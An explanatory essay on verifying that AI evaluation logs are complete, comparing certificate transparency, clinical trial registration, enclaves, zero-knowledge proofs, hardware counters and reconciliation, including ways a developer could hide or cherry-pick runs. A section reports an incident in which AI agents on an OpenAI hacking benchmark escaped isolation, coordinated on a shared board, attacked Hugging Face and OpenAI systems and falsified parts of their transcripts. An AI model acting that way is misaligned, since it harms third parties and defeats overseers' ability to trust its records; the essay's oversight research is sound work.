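A 2015 case shows how an acceptance rule can reveal what an organisation's own report leaves out. Google found a certificate for google.com in the logs that it had never requested. Thawte, a certificate authority owned by Symantec, had issued it as a test, and it was in the logs because Chrome already required receipts for certificates of that type. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more by searching the logs, and Symantec then raised its count to more than 2,600. From June 2016, Chrome required Symantec to log every new certificate.

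An acceptance rule still doesn't prove that the logs are complete. Some certificates work only inside a company's network or with software that doesn't check for receipts, and nobody knows how many of these are missing from the logs. This matters little to web users, because a certificate their browser would reject can't deceive them.

### Why medical journals required registration

Medicine has tried an acceptance rule on a problem closer to that of AI evaluation. A drug company that tests a treatment in several clinical trials may publish only the favourable ones. In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals, including the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial for publication only if it was in a public registry. ICMJE's *Clinical Trial Registration* required trials that began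 enrolling after 1 July 2005 to register by the time they enrolled their first patient. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005. The rule exempted early trials of toxicity and of how the body processes a drug, much as a developer might want to exempt pilots.

De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues (2005), in *Update on Trials Registration*, report that some companies complied without revealing much, entering "investigational drug" in place of the drug's name in the US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov. The editors responded that they would treat a registration with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate. A developer could similarly satisfy a rule requiring evaluation logs with entries labelled "internal test", so the rule needs to specify what each entry must contain.

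To measure how many trials escaped the rule, researchers needed a list of trials that didn't come from the registries. Sponsors normally need approval from a research ethics committee before enrolling patients, and some committees let researchers see their files. *Nonregistration, discontinuation, and nonpublication of randomized trials* (Speich, Gryaznov and colleagues, 2022) followed 326 trials that committees in Switzerland, the UK, Germany and Canada had approved in 2012. *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials* (Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, 2025) did the same for 347 trials approved in 2016. Both teams searched several registries for each trial.

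| Year of approval | Published in a journal | Of these, unregistered | Not published in a journal | Of these, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 256 | 4 (2%) | 70 | 15 (21%) |
| 2016 | 249 | 2 (1%) | 98 | 18 (18%) |

Almost all published trials were registered, but about one in five unpublished trials were not. Checking only published trials would therefore overstate how many trials are registered. This gap would be expected if researchers register in order to publish, but carelessness could also explain part of it, since a team that forgets to register may also fail to write up its results. Some of the 20 unregistered trials from 2016 may never have enrolled anyone, which would make the true share of unregistered trials lower.

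Registering a trial doesn't ensure that its results are reported. Of the 327 registered trials from 2016, 53 had no results in either a journal or a registry eight and a half years after approval. Trials that stopped early had nearly five times the odds of going unreported that completed trials had. Not all of this is concealment. The most common reason for stopping was that too few patients joined, and all 12 trials that stopped because the treatment looked futile did report results. Trials without industry funding were about four times as likely as industry trials to have no results, although companies have the stronger financial motive to hide them. In AI evaluation, too, neglect may account for more missing runs than fraud does, and a verifier can't tell from the gap alone which one caused it.

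American law also requires sponsors of most trials of regulated products beyond the earliest phase to submit results to ClinicalTrials.gov, generally within a year of completion, whether or not a journal publishes them. RTTNews' *FDA Reminds 2200 Sponsors And Researchers To Disclose Trial Results* (2026) reports that an internal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) analysis found no submitted results for 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under this requirement. Some of those results may have appeared in journals instead. On 30 March 2026 the agency wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, linked to over 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily. Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Sends Notices To More Than 2,200 Sponsors* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists stronger measures, including fines, criminal action and the loss of government grants. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance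 letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the agency sent formal noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma in October.

The FDA could write to these sponsors only because their trials were in the registry, so its 29.6% doesn't include unregistered trials. Speich and colleagues found those trials through the ethics committees that had approved them, but AI evaluation has no equivalent body whose permission a developer needs before testing a model.

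### Nobody has to accept a withheld run

Acceptance rules could still improve AI evaluation. Suppose insurers and government buyers accepted a test result only if it was in the developer's registered log, with an opening entry that predates the run. A developer would then have to log every result it wanted to use. If A is the set of results that others accept, the rule ensures that A ⊆ Lₜ. The verifier wants Pₜ ⊆ Lₜ, but the rule doesn't cover runs that the developer never asks anyone to accept.

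Unlogged web certificates that browsers never see are harmless, because a false certificate does damage only when a browser accepts it. An unfavourable evaluation run, however, helps the developer only if nobody sees it, so the developer loses nothing if insurers refuse it.

Clinical trials lie between these cases. A sponsor doesn't need a journal to accept a failed trial, but the rule has some force because the sponsor must register before it knows whether the result will be worth publishing. Rehearsing with a secret trial is expensive because a trial takes years and involves hospitals and patients. An evaluation run may take an hour, so a developer can rehearse in private before it registers, and the official run will still meet the acceptance rule as if it were the first attempt.

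### Claims that survive an incomplete record

Missing runs can undermine a developer's claims about the past, but not claims that the verifier can test again.

| Claim | What the verifier needs |
|---|---|
| The model has solved this task at least once | One authentic entry |
| The 200 planned runs averaged seven successes | Every entry the plan lists |
| With this prompt, the model solves about 35% of tasks of this kind | Access to the model, with fresh tasks and seeds |
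| No run in testing exceeded seven successes | Every run performed |
| The model never attacked another computer in testing | Every run performed |

A verifier can test the claimed 35% success rate without relying on the cleverly filtered log of 200 runs. They choose 50 new sets of 20 tasks from the same pool, choose the seeds, and have the model attempt all 1,000 tasks. If the attempts are independent, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points either way. A result near 40% would contradict the developer's claim, even if the verifier never found the 800 missing runs.

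This works only if the verifier tests the same model in the same way. The developer may have spent weeks finding a prompt that raises the success rate to 60%, but logged only runs with a plain prompt. The verifier's test with the plain prompt would confirm the 35% claimed in the table, but a reader who took that to mean the model *can't* do better would be misled. Checking a claim about the best result anyone has got from the model requires a record of all past runs.

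New runs can't settle a developer's claim that a model never attacked another computer during testing. Suppose the model does this once in 10,000 runs on average. A developer who made 50,000 runs would have seen about five attacks. A verifier who makes 1,000 new runs has about a 90% chance of seeing none, and could wrongly conclude that the developer's record of no attacks is correct.

The verifier can replace the claim with a weaker one about rates. If a behaviour occurs with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. After 1,000 runs without the behaviour, the verifier can rule out rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such runs. For serious but rare behaviour, that many runs may be too expensive, and the developer's own record, if complete, would be far more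 informative than anything the verifier could afford to produce.

### What a leaked run can prove

A log can help prove that a record is incomplete, but it can't prove that a record is complete. Zhao shows that supporting a claim about every action requires records that would reveal any exception, while a single authentic exception is enough to contradict the claim.

Suppose the developer signs a statement that its log contains every run of the 20 hacking tasks made between 1 March and 30 April on any checkpoint from the March training effort. Witnesses have countersigned the final log head for that period. In June, the engineer gives a regulator the transcript of her Friday run, in which the model solved 11 tasks. The regulator opens every entry and doesn't find that run.

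Without a log, the developer could claim that the run had always been in its files and nobody had asked for it, or quietly add the run to the record. The countersigned log head rules out both, and the signed scope stops the developer from arguing that informal tests on an engineer's machine were never part of the claim.

The regulator also has to establish that the transcript is authentic and that the run happened within the period. This is the hard part, because an unlogged run has no signed entry and a disgruntled employee could invent a run. The regulator could demand the checkpoint and repeat the run with the same prompt and seed, which should give nearly the same answers. That would show that the model produces this transcript, but not when it first did so. The engineer can help by using the developer's own techniques and timestamping a salted hash of the transcript on the Friday, so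 that she can prove months later that it existed then. The timestamp also protects the developer from a false accusation over a run made after the period ended.

The risk of a leak should deter some developers, because hiding a run now requires a signed false statement that any of several people could expose. How much it deters them depends on the penalty and on how likely a leak is. A developer may not worry if only one engineer knows about the run and it trusts that engineer.

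Opening the entire log to look for one run exposes many unrelated entries. A proof of non-membership avoids this. Certificate logs store entries in order of arrival, so an entry could be anywhere. Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a tree in which an entry's contents determine its position, so each possible entry has only one place. The developer proves that an entry is absent by showing that its place is empty. It can't do this for an entry that is in the tree, or prove inclusion for one that isn't, so it could give only one valid answer about the engineer's run.

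The proof covers only the set the developer committed to. Meiklejohn and colleagues designed their tree for training data, so that a company could prove, for example, that it had not trained a model on a particular book. They caution that such proofs mean little unless the commitment matches the data the company actually used. A company that trained on the book but left it out of the commitment could still give a valid proof that the book is not in the tree. Likewise, a developer that left the engineer's run out of its log could give a valid proof that the log has no entry for it. One remedy Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest for training data is a protected processor that creates the commitment itself during the computation.

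## Trusted hardware and zero-knowledge proofs that tie a result to a model and a test

When a developer's own engineers and machines produce every log entry, a verifier can't tell whether the score in an entry is true. Two techniques address this. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and can sign a statement about what it ran. A zero-knowledge proof lets a verifier check that a computation gave a certain result without seeing secret inputs such as the model's weights. With either one, a verifier can check that a score came from a particular model attempting particular tasks. Neither technique shows how many other runs the developer made. An enclave can help count runs, but only if the developer can't use the weights anywhere else.

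### How a verifier checks an enclave

The owner of an ordinary computer can read and change anything in its memory. The processor encrypts an enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The owner can still switch the machine off or cut its network connection.

The manufacturer builds a secret into each chip, from which the chip derives a signing key, and publishes certificates for the matching public keys. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how the chip uses its key to identify software. As the enclave starts, each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control. In simplified form, the measurement after layer k is

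Mₖ = H(Mₖ₋₁ ‖ H(layer k))

Trusted hardware can build a hash chain from the firmware, the operating system and finally the test program. A change to any layer changes the last hash, called the measurement. The chip signs the measurement, and the signed statement is called an attestation.

Suppose a verifier wants to send confidential hacking tasks to an enclave on the developer's premises. She picks a random number and asks for an attestation that includes it. Bicakci lists the three checks she then makes:

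1. The signature is valid under the chip manufacturer's certificates.
2. The measurement matches the software she expects.
3. The attestation contains her random number, so it is not an old one.

The attestation also includes a public key that the enclave has just generated. She encrypts the tasks with that key so that only this enclave can decrypt them.

For the second check she needs to know which software the measurement stands for. If she has only the developer's word, she knows that the enclave runs some fixed program but not which one. Trask and colleagues recommend building each layer from public source code so that every build gives an identical file. Anyone can then rebuild the software and publish its measurement, and one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a substitute.

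The chip measures software only as it loads. If the operating system accepts remote logins, an administrator could change the test program after the chip has signed the attestation. The verifier therefore has to compare hashes and also read the software, or rely on somebody who has read it.

### Attestable Audits

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a procedure for safety tests in which the developer and the auditor don't trust each other. It has four steps:

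1. **Preparation.** This step is optional. The developer checks an enclave's attestation, encrypts its model for that enclave and uploads it. The enclave compresses the model by storing each weight with fewer bits, and signs a statement linking the hash of the original to the hash of the compressed version.
2. **Audit.** A fresh enclave attests to its software. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test code and data. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither party's code can interfere with the rest, and outputs one overall result.
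3. **Publication.** The enclave signs the hashes of the model, the test and the result together, and the signed statement goes into a transparency log.
4. **User check.** The developer serves its model to customers from another enclave, which fetches the statements from the log and stops if the model's hash doesn't match. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking the model, its audit result, the customer's prompt and the answer.

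A developer may have a commercial reason to submit one version of a model for testing and sell another, a problem that Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) describe in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The fourth step would let a customer detect the swap, but the developer would have to serve its product from enclaves.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which can't use graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that normally run large models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered multiple-choice knowledge questions, summaries and toxic conversations. The table compares the enclave with two ordinary CPU runs and an uncompressed copy on a GPU.

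| | Enclave, 4 cores | CPU, 4 cores | CPU, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary quality (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic outputs | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The paper says the enclave costs 2.2 times as much as CPU inference and 21.7 times as much as GPU inference. The first figure agrees with the table, but the second doesn't, because the enclave's $5.80 is about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The ratio of 21.7 fits the four-core CPU run without an enclave, so the paper seems to have used the wrong column.

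Speed would be a bigger obstacle than cost. If 200 runs of the hacking tasks used a million tokens each, one such enclave would need more than three years to finish them, while the GPU would need 11 or 12 days.

With 500 prompts, the differences in accuracy between the three CPU runs could be due to chance. The uncompressed model did noticeably better, which Schnabl and colleagues attribute to its higher precision and a different context size. The gap matters for tests of dangerous abilities because a developer benefits from testing a weaker version. The attestation would correctly link the compressed model to the original, but readers could still mistake the compressed model's low score for the original's.

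### The cost of enclaves on GPUs

Recent NVIDIA data-centre chips remove most of this overhead because they can extend an enclave from the CPU to the GPU. The verifier checks an attestation from each chip, and all data passing between them is encrypted.

Measurements of the slowdown from confidential mode vary widely. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that NVIDIA's H100 processed 4–8% fewer tokens in this mode. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the loss on the later H200 shrinks as inputs get longer and the GPU handles more of them at once. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured a larger loss on a rented Google Cloud machine. They report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, calculated as a share of the slower speed. As a share of normal speed, the losses are about 15% and 17%.

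*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains much of the variation. On NVIDIA's B200, the researchers measured a performance loss of about 1–3% with well-configured software and 30–40% with unmodified software. The computation itself is no slower, but each command to the GPU takes at least 12 microseconds longer because it passes through an encrypted channel. Software that bundles its commands avoids most of the delay. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which may benefit from low figures, but they publish the settings behind each one. Even a loss of 20% would add only two or three days to a 12-day series of tests.

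### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

Outside evaluators want to keep their test questions secret so that the answers don't end up in a model's training data, and developers don't want to hand over their weights. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind and its partners had used enclaves to keep both secret.

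Two organisations tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial Google model. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had processed them before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The tests ran on the type of Google Cloud machine that Wang and colleagues measured, with an Intel processor and one H100. PySyft, a program by the non-profit OpenMined, managed the exchange. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Anthropic and the UK's AI institute used only public material in an earlier trial in 2024.

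In the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, each side first requests the signed hash of the enclave's software. Both then upload their code and confidential files, and the enclave runs code only after both sides have approved it. A developer can hide part of its code if software confirms that the hidden part uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The pilot fell short of this design in three ways, which Trask and colleagues disclose. Gemini relies on proprietary code that they couldn't replace with open-source functions in time, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders can't rebuild the operating system and get the same file, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

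The measurements covered the software loaded at the start, before the weights arrived. Trask and colleagues describe no published hash of the weights and no signed statement of a score like those Attestable Audits produces. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the outputs themselves, and the technical report includes no scores. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can keep their secrets from each other during a test, but an outsider couldn't use it to confirm that a customer gets the model AVERI tested.

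It does help with completeness in one respect, because AVERI can count the runs on its own prompts. Google did not have the prompts, and every official run needed the evaluator's approval. AVERI can still miss the same things as the operator of an outside test site.

### Trusting the chip maker

An attestation is only as reliable as the company that certifies the chip. Trask and colleagues say that the guarantee holds if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to collude against the user. The processor's lowest layers of software are closed, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. But every customer gets the same software, which makes it hard to target one of them, and a verifier can reject outdated versions. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer. A sceptical verifier would want separate companies in these roles.

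In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that undermined attestation on current processors. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to resist attackers with physical access to the machine. A bank that rents computers from a cloud company it trusts may accept that limit, but it matters much more when a developer tests its own model in its own building, because the developer has both a motive to cheat and access to the machine. The test machine should therefore be in a data centre that the developer doesn't control.

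Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating every step on enclaves from several manufacturers. A verifier could then rely on whichever manufacturer she trusts, but the weights and test questions would be less safe, since breaking any one of the enclaves would expose them. This kind of attestation also doesn't extend to the AI chips that Google and Amazon design themselves, as Song (2026) notes in *FlashProve-Next*.

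### What a zero-knowledge proof of a score states

Zero-knowledge proofs don't depend on a chip maker. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, applied them to model evaluation. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, H(W), and for each test question x it publishes

(x, f(x), π, H(W))

f(x) is the model's answer, and π is a proof that a model whose weights have the hash H(W) gives this answer to x. Anyone can check π without seeing the weights. A further proof can combine all the answers and reveal only the overall score. A customer who later suspects that the developer has switched models can demand a proof for any answer and check that the proof contains the same H(W).

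South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, to prove one inference by a language model with only 250,000 weights. One inference yields a single token. The developer also needed a 219-gigabyte file to produce the proofs. Checking the proof took less than three seconds.

A proof protects the developer's secrets better than the evaluator's, because the developer has to see the questions to run the model on them. Wang (2026) acknowledges this in *NanoZK*, a proof system that hides the weights from auditors but not the prompt from the developer. An enclave can hide the weights from auditors and the prompt from the developer.

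Tests that involve tools are also harder to verify. In a hacking task, the model sends commands to a simulated server and reads the replies. A proof can show that the model chose each command after reading the previous replies, but not that the server was working. A developer could configure the server to refuse every connection and then produce a valid proof that the model solved nothing. Song says that FlashProve-Next doesn't guarantee that replies from outside tools are true. An enclave can run the simulated server alongside the model, so its attestation covers both.

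### How quickly the cost of proofs has fallen

Newer systems generate proofs much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares several of them by proving time per weight and token, in picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The fourth column of the table uses these rates to estimate the proving time for 1,000 tokens from a model that uses 30 billion weights per token.

| System | Largest model compared | Picoseconds per weight and token | 1,000 tokens, 30 billion weights | Hides the weights |
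|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 2024 | Llama-2-13B | 30.2 | 15 minutes | Yes |
| FlashProve, 2026 | A much larger model that uses part of its weights for each token | 0.56 | 17 seconds | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.48–0.75 | 14–23 seconds | No |

The systems ran on different GPUs and prove slightly different things, so the table gives only a rough ranking.

A better estimate of the time zkLLM would need to prove a 2,000-token answer is 13 minutes, rather than the older figure of about 18 days that *DiFR* (2025) repeats. The older figure comes from multiplying a proof time of 803 seconds by 2,000. At the rate in the table, however, those 803 seconds already cover about 2,000 tokens. One pass over the finished text is enough to check every token.

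At FlashProve's rate, proving 200 runs of a million tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, would take one GPU about 130 days, or 130 GPUs about one day. A large developer could afford that. The actual proving time would be longer, because FlashProve's rate was measured on texts of about 1,000 tokens, and longer transcripts take more work per token. Song estimates that FlashProve takes 71–93 times as long to prove a result as a machine with eight GPUs takes just to read the text. Systems without such specialised GPU software remain much slower. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports 104 seconds for the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, on a text of 16 tokens.

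*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs about the training of language models. According to the paper, the developer has to compute the commitment to the released weights only once and can reuse it in later audits. The paper's timings are sums of separate measurements on artificial data, so they are weaker evidence than a complete test.

Most of these systems also prove the computation of a slightly altered model. They replace the usual rounded decimal arithmetic with whole numbers, and over a long text the altered model can give different answers from the real one. Song's system checks the real arithmetic, with some tolerance for rounding, and samples parts of the computation at random. With its default settings, a developer could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass.

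That tolerance suits Song's purpose of catching companies that secretly serve a cheaper model, since small substitutions save little money. In a safety test, however, a few changed tokens can turn a successful attack into a failed one. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) also gains speed by checking less. It found that a zkLLM proof took 388 seconds for a model with seven billion weights. In its own scheme, the developer commits to all the intermediate values in milliseconds and reveals only those along one path through the network. An evaluator should prefer a complete proof for a short, decisive transcript, even if it takes hours.

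### Five genuine results and one report

Suppose the developer runs the 20 hacking tasks five times in an enclave and the model solves 9, 10, 5, 8 and 11 of them. The limit is again eight. The developer has five valid attestations and submits only the one for the third run. The hashes of the model and the tasks are correct, the signature is genuine, and the model did solve five tasks in that run.

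The verifier's random number doesn't stop a developer from running a test several times and reporting only the best score. It shows that the enclave produced the attestation after she chose the number, but the developer can start five enclaves with the same number. A transparency log doesn't help either if the developer can withhold results from it. An enclave has to send its messages through the owner's network connection, so the owner can look at the score and block the message to the log.

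Zero-knowledge proofs make selective reporting even easier. South and colleagues recommend running the model first and producing the proof later, which is sensible for a busy service. This order lets a developer run the test five times at normal speed, look at the scores, and prove only the best one. Song explains that such a proof shows that the developer holds a valid computation but doesn't identify the machine that ran it.

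Repeating a test does not rule out selective reporting. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studied this problem in explanations of a model's decisions. It concludes that reproducing a reported result shows that the stated procedure could have produced it, but not that it represents all the runs performed. Results varied so much with the random seed that the selected ones looked ordinary.

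### An enclave that counts its runs

*Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) proposes that researchers run experiments under an observing program. When each run ends, the program registers it with an outside service, even if the run failed or was interrupted, so the final record shows how many runs took place and how many the researchers kept. The paper acknowledges that this method doesn't cover runs made outside the observing program, and that ordinary software can't detect a script that does heavy computing and then prints numbers its author chose.

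If the observer is part of the attested software in an enclave, the developer can't tamper with it unnoticed. However, an enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it has to save its count of completed runs, say 136, to a disk that the developer controls. Encryption and a signature stop the developer from changing the saved file, but not from replacing it with yesterday's copy, which is also validly encrypted and signed. If that copy has a count of 129, the enclave will start run 130 a second time.

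The remedy is a hardware counter that can't go backwards. In 2007, Byung-Gon Chun and colleagues proposed attested append-only memory, a small trusted component with a log that its owner can extend but not rewrite. In 2009, TrInc, by Dave Levin and colleagues, reduced the component to little more than a counter and a signing key. When the owner submits a message, TrInc moves the counter forward and signs the old value, the new value and the hash of the message. It never signs two different messages for the same new value. Both designs were meant to stop computers in a network from sending conflicting messages to different partners, but the counter also reveals when someone has restored a disk to an earlier state.

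An evaluation enclave could combine such a counter with control of the weights and an outside log. The weights stay encrypted on disk, and several outside trustees share the key. Each run would go as follows:

1. The enclave attests to its software. The trustees check the measurement and release the key only to the approved test program.
2. The enclave moves the counter from 136 to 137 and sends an opening entry with that number to the log. It waits for a receipt before the first model call.
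3. The model attempts the tasks.
4. The enclave sends a closing entry with the hash of the transcript and an encrypted score, and again waits for a receipt.
5. Only then does it show the developer the score.

The order matters because the developer can switch the machine off at any time. If it does so during step 3, the log has an opening entry without a closing one, and the run counts as a crash under the test plan. The developer also has to decide whether to switch it off without knowing the score, so it can't single out bad runs unless it guesses the score from how long the run takes. Because it might do that, the enclave should release every result after the same fixed time.

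If the counter stands at 1,000 before a series of 200 planned runs and at 1,203 afterwards, the verifier asks about the three extra runs. Each chip has its own counter, so the trustees should release the key only to chips on a fixed list. Otherwise the developer could move its practice runs to another machine. An outside log with witnesses could largely replace the counter, because the enclave can look up the last run's number there. The counter is most useful if the developer operates the log.

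### Copies of the weights outside the enclave

This arrangement counts every run only if nobody can use the weights without it. A developer that trained the model on ordinary machines already has a readable copy. A model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An engineer can load that copy on another machine and run the 20 tasks without moving the counter from 136 or adding an entry to the log. The developer can delete its copies, but it can't prove that it deleted them all.

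The weights would therefore have to be encrypted from the start of training. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10–13% when they trained models in enclaves on eight GPUs in one machine. They didn't measure the loss for training on thousands of GPUs in many machines, which is how developers train their largest models. Trask and colleagues describe even evaluation across many machines as a next step.

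Encrypted training would not be enough either, because the developer needs the model for other work. If the trustees also release the key to an approved chat program so that the company can serve its customers, an engineer can type the hacking tasks into the chat window, copy out the answers and score them by hand. To catch this, every approved program would have to log every model call, and a verifier would have to pick out the tests from millions of ordinary conversations. Researchers also create new versions every day by fine-tuning the model, and each version needs the same protection.

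The arrangement works better for a testing contractor that never receives a readable copy of the weights. The developer can encrypt them so that only the approved test program on the contractor's machine can open them. If the chip is sound, the contractor can't run the model without advancing the counter, and the contractor's log can show every run. The developer can still run the same tests on its own copy.

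## Counting runs independently of the developer's log

A run on an ordinary copy of the weights adds no entry to the log and does not advance any counter in an enclave. But it still uses processors and electricity, usually sends data over a network, and may leave records in other systems. A verifier can compare these traces with the log. Checking a record against a separate source that should show the same events is called reconciliation.

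### Tracing into the books

Suppose a company's books list 500 purchases, and an auditor suspects that others were left out. She could check each entry against the supplier's invoice, which is called vouching, without learning of a purchase that nobody entered.

To test completeness, she has to work in the opposite direction, which auditors call tracing. The warehouse fills in a slip for every delivery and has 510 slips. She picks 50 at random and looks for each delivery in the books. If the bookkeeper left out ten deliveries, the auditor has about a 65% chance of picking at least one of them. Auditors also look at payments made in the weeks after the financial year ends, because a company that hid a debt in December may have to pay it in January.

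If the bookkeeper also ran the warehouse, he could leave the ten deliveries out of both records. A second record is still useful when other people in the same company keep it for another purpose, because fraud then requires more accomplices and an honest mistake rarely affects both records in the same way.

A verifier can easily vouch an AI evaluation log by picking a logged run, asking for its transcript and scoring it again. To trace, she needs a record of runs that is independent of the log, as delivery slips are of a ledger, so that she can check whether each run was logged.

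### A tracing test at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether agents can break into software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done.

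The investigators worked with a set of transcripts, each covering a single agent, and a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. Every message should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so the investigators could use the messages to check whether the transcripts were complete.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could find the author of only three of these among the transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. The first transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, which the investigators could not have learned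 from those transcripts alone.

After their first visit, the investigators asked for broader data. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing set and disclose its limits, because collecting everything would have taken much longer. After the second visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for the board's location in the storage system, similar to one the investigators had proposed. Some were already in the first set, so the two sets together contained about 1,300 distinct transcripts.

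The investigators then traced another 100 random messages. They found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases, the agent but not the action in six, and neither in one. (Their report's detailed breakdown adds up to 101, so one of the counts is slightly off.) Most of the six came from periods that the transcripts didn't cover, because a transcript ended early or a reset of the agent's computer had erased its recent activity. The investigators concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it.

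An evaluation log can have the same two kinds of gap, with some runs missing entirely and others cut short. A sample of 100 also leaves some uncertainty. At 95% confidence, the true gap could be as high as almost 5% if one message is untraced, and about 13% if seven are. The investigators separately estimated that resets had erased 3–4% of the agents' activity, which supports the lower end.

### What OpenAI decided

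OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said that a model first gained administrator access to the affected storage system on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after that, but the investigation didn't cover those attacks. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

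OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR states that, except where noted, this removed nothing important to its conclusions. Such terms are common. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

The message board isn't fully independent evidence, since that copy also came from OpenAI. The company made it on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. The investigators saw no agent succeed in deleting a message and thought it unlikely that any had, but couldn't rule it out. Some agents also communicated elsewhere, and some had falsified small parts of their transcripts. Because there was so much data, the investigators left most of the tracing to AI agents, which made mistakes in other parts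 of the analysis.

The test also covers only agents that used the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and tracing messages can't reveal a missing transcript from an agent that never wrote a message. The result is strong evidence that the investigators had most of the activity on the board during one week, but it is no evidence that they had every run.

### Adding up computation

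Every evaluation run uses processors, including the majority that post no messages. In compute accounting, the operator of a data centre lists what its chips did, and a verifier checks the list and compares the total with what the chips could have done. A thousand chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verified work adds up to 700,000, at most 20,000 chip-hours remain for anything undeclared. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes this as a way to prove a negative claim, such as that a company has not trained a model above some size.

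Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out an early detailed scheme for monitoring chips. It has three parts:

1. Software built into each chip saves a hash of part of the model's weights at random moments.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, which has to account for the saved hashes.
3. Governments track sales of chips, so that nobody can secretly acquire a large number of them.

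Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips. A small training run uses few chips, so the inspectors need a bigger sample to catch it. Suppose an owner has 100,000 chips and inspectors want a 90% chance of finding a forbidden training run. For a run that would occupy about 4,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for a year, they need about 60 inspections a year. For a run the size of GPT-3's, which would occupy ten H100s for a year, they need about 24,300.

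### Why totals can't reveal an evaluation

An evaluation is much smaller than either. Suppose a developer secretly runs the 20 hacking tasks ten times, using a million tokens each time. If the model uses 100 billion weights per token and each weight takes two arithmetic operations, the ten runs take about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. One H100 at full speed, which Shavit puts at 10¹⁵ operations per second, would finish them in 33 minutes. GPT-3's training took more than 150,000 times as much computation. In Shavit's example, a chip saves a hash about once every ten days, so the chance that it saves one during the ten runs is about 1 in 430.

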